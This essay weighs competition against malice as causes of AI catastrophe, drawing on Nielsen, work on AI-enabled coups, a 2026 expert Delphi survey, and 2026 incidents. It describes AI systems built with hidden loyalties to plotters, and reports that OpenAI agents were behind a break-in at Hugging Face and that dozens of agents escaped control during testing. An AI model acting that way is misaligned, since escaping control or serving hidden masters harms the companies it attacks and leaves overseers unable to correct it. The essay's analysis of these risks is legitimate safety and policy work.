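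The scenario also involves malice, because people deliberately attack the power grids and others use AI to make biological weapons. A faulty update to a widely used AI system could instead cause the blackout by accident, and competition could help explain why the developer hadn't tested the update and why so many companies depended on the system. Even then, the blackout would become a catastrophe only if governments had neglected backups for years and repair crews failed to restore power in time. Competition could make each of these failures more likely, but it wouldn't be enough without them.

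## Competition compared with malice as a source of danger

Someone who set out to cause a catastrophe could do so without any competitive pressure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with expertise in science and technology. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had been predicting. They made chemical and biological weapons, and the cult's attacks killed dozens of people. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million.

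Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says that many groups have wanted to end the world, but few have been competent enough to make even limited progress toward it. He worries that advanced AI will "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

### How deliberate harm could reach a million deaths

Malicious use requires less of an AI system than most unintended disasters do. An attacker needs only a model that follows instructions, whereas an AI takeover also requires the system to have the wrong aims and escape control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse of systems with little autonomy can cause severe harm. Grey and Segerie expect AI to remove bottlenecks that have protected people so far, so that one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts.

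Suppose one person in 10 million, or about 830 people worldwide, would kill a million others if they could. If only one person in 10,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to intent, the chance that any of the 830 has it is less than one in ten. If AI gives that ability to one person in ten, about 83 of the 830 will have it.

The illustration probably exaggerates the danger, because an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as skill, and has to avoid the police. Aum had money, scientists and years to prepare, and it still failed to kill on the scale it wanted.

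Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe another deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who try to seize a country usually need help from thousands of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI could do that work instead, in three ways:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the government and armed forces later adopt.
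- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

A coup leaves humans in control, though very few of them. It becomes a catastrophe in the sense of a million deaths only if the new rulers kill on that scale, as several twentieth-century dictatorships did. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent a coup, since an AI that reliably follows orders will follow a plotter's orders unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

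Nielsen thinks people argue too much about whether machines will escape control. In his view, the danger is the power that AI confers, whether a person or a machine wields it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one yet, but an AI that greatly sped up science might find one centuries earlier than people would have without it.

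Even Nielsen's case for worrying about the people who use AI includes competition. He answers the objection that governments can watch the few people who want to destroy the world by arguing that many more want power over others, and that rivals would push one another to acquire more dangerous kinds of power.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt. Laboratories can screen orders for dangerous biological material, police can investigate, and defenders will have AI too. He expects this to work in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up if capabilities jump. Competition speeds up AI development, so it could also weaken defences against malice.

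Nielsen also argues that alignment research can add to the danger. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots more polite, which helped ChatGPT succeed and set off a race. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. That claim seems too strong, because unskilled attackers have the most to gain from AI, and a model that refuses to help will stop many of them. His argument is stronger for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards cheaply.

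### What 272 experts believed

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is one of the few attempts to compare competition and misuse numerically. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

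The study covered 24 risks. Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

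Raters did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | Probability with practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
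| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |

Raters judged competition as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, but gave it a lower probability of catastrophe. The 4.4-point difference in probability is too small to rank them firmly, because their intervals overlap between 15.1 and 21.6 per cent. If the two groups of raters were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from competition being about 3 points higher to it being about 12 points lower.

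More raters would narrow the intervals, but the categories would still overlap. If a race led a developer to release an unsafe system and a terrorist used it to make a weapon, a rater could reasonably count the deaths under competition, under weapons, or under dangerous capabilities, a category that includes misuse, misalignment and accidents. The weapons category also isn't purely about malice, because it includes national programmes for autonomous weapons, which a government may build only to deter an attack.

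Practical mitigations reduce the figure for competition by more than half, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks by a little over 40%. The raters may have thought competition was easier to deal with, but the study can't establish this, partly because it left the mitigations vague. One rater may have imagined a treaty and another a few new standards.

All these figures are averages of people's beliefs, not measured frequencies, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. The raters may also have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably take the subject seriously, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

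The 21 per cent is also too high to use as an estimate of the chance of a million deaths, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the study.

Another question let all the participants choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came top, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five. On this question, deliberate harm worried the participants more than competition did. But some may have thought of competition as a cause of the other risks rather than a harm itself, and participants did say that race pressure made the most severe risks more likely.

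### When both causes are present

Competition and malice can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of catastrophe:

| | Malice present | Malice absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition present** | An attacker uses a model that its developer released in haste | A hurried developer releases a misaligned system that nobody can stop |
| **Competition absent** | The head of the only advanced AI project uses it to seize power and kill opponents | A developer with no rivals makes a fatal mistake |

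Curiosity can also be dangerous (bottom right cell). Nielsen cites biologists who were working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that might spread unchecked because immune systems wouldn't recognise them. Many of those scientists later published a warning and gave up the work.

Blame is hardest to assign in the top left cell. Suppose a developer knows that users can get around its model's safeguards and needs six weeks to fix the problem, but releases the model unfixed because a rival is about to launch. An attacker then uses it to help make a weapon, which kills a million people. The flaw would have killed nobody without the attacker, but the attack would also have failed without the rival, because the developer would have fixed the model first.

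Suppose an AI catastrophe killed a million people and required both competition and malice. Removing either cause would have saved all of them, so blaming each cause for the deaths its removal would have prevented gives a total of two million, twice the number who died. Splitting the blame equally corrects the total, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

The case gets harder if the rival's model has the same flaw. The attacker could then have used either model, so each company could truthfully say that its own haste made no difference, even though the deaths would not have happened if both had taken the six weeks. Courts that ask whether one company's conduct changed the outcome could hold neither responsible.

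Competition and malice can usefully be compared by how much a remedy for each would reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody attempts a catastrophic attack using an AI system, and that the system's safeguards fail half the time after a hasty release and one time in twenty after a careful one. The risk of disaster is then 10 per cent with a hasty release and 1 per cent with a careful one. Police work that prevented half of all attempts would lower the risk by five percentage points in the first case but only half a point in the second. The value of stopping attackers therefore depends on how careful developers are, and the value of careful development depends on how likely an attack is.

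This combination has a mild precedent. According to Grey and Segerie, language models that could write misinformation and malware became widely available in 2022 and 2023, partly because of racing, before anyone had robust countermeasures.

### Two kinds of incident in 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation.

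People planned both the Russian and the Iranian deceptions, and ChatGPT did what they asked. Competition between AI companies had no obvious part in either. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the material in the Russian case was original work by local employees who apparently did not know who employed them. A slower release might therefore have changed little in that case, though the Russians did use ChatGPT for other tasks, including creating fake leaked documents.

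The July break-in at Hugging Face was different, because no person had intended OpenAI's agents to harm the company.

California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and alleges that it told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

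These are allegations of negligence and deception, neither of which requires a wish to harm anyone. They also don't establish that competition was the cause. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Such a widespread challenge could mean that every laboratory is hurrying, or that the technical problem is hard.

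Neither kind of incident came close to a catastrophe, so they are poor evidence about which cause is more likely to kill a million people. They do suggest that the two problems need different responses. OpenAI could deal with the propagandists by closing their accounts. After the breach, it had no hostile customer to ban, so it had to change how it isolated and monitored its own models.

### What the answer changes

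If competition is the main danger, governments should change what developers gain by hurrying, through liability, compulsory testing or a common limit on speed. If malice is the main danger, they should control who can use the most capable systems, protect those systems from thieves and watch for people planning attacks. Some measures help with both. A rule that every developer must fix known weaknesses before release removes the advantage of skipping the work and gives attackers less to exploit. Other measures reduce one danger and increase another:

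| Measure | Effect on haste | Effect on deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers pay for the harm their models do | Makes cutting safety less profitable | Encourages better safeguards, but doesn't deter a determined attacker |
| Check users and close suspicious accounts | Little effect | Stops some attackers, but not those with a downloaded model |
| Let anyone download the best models | May reduce the reward for being first | Helps attackers, but makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI |
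| Merge developers into one project | Less racing between the merged companies | Fewer systems to protect from theft, but more power in a few hands |

Researchers have studied the last measure most closely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) analyzes what would happen if Western governments combined their countries' AGI projects. The companies would stop racing one another, though regulation might bring much of the same benefit without a merger. Competition also helps safety somewhat, because companies examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible than their rivals.

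Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause, but it might also lead China to pool its own resources and try harder to steal the technology. The merged project would probably be harder to steal from but also a more valuable target.

Merging AI projects into one would more clearly increase the risk of concentrated power. With several projects, engineers at one company have the knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing at another. A hidden loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe would probably be easier to conceal if no outsiders had comparable expertise. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and would work more closely with the government. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because of these risks, though it considers the overall effect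 very unclear.

Suppose a merger lowered the risk of a disaster caused by haste from 10 to 6 per cent. If a violent seizure of power would be equally bad, and the two risks simply add up, the merger would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of a seizure by less than four percentage points. Nobody can estimate either change that precisely, but a government that counted only the risk from haste would approve the merger without considering whether it made a seizure of power more likely.

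The project could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could help by limiting what the project may do with its money. These safeguards would be easier to reverse than competition between independent companies, because the people running the project would have both the power and a reason to remove them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a joint project between countries, but it also gives concentration of power as one of the main reasons for hesitation.

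Nielsen would rather strengthen governments and public defences outside the AI companies, which fits his worry about handing great power to a few organisations. But this approach also has a difficulty, because defenders in many places would need access to capable AI, and the more people have access, the more likely one of them is to use it to attack.
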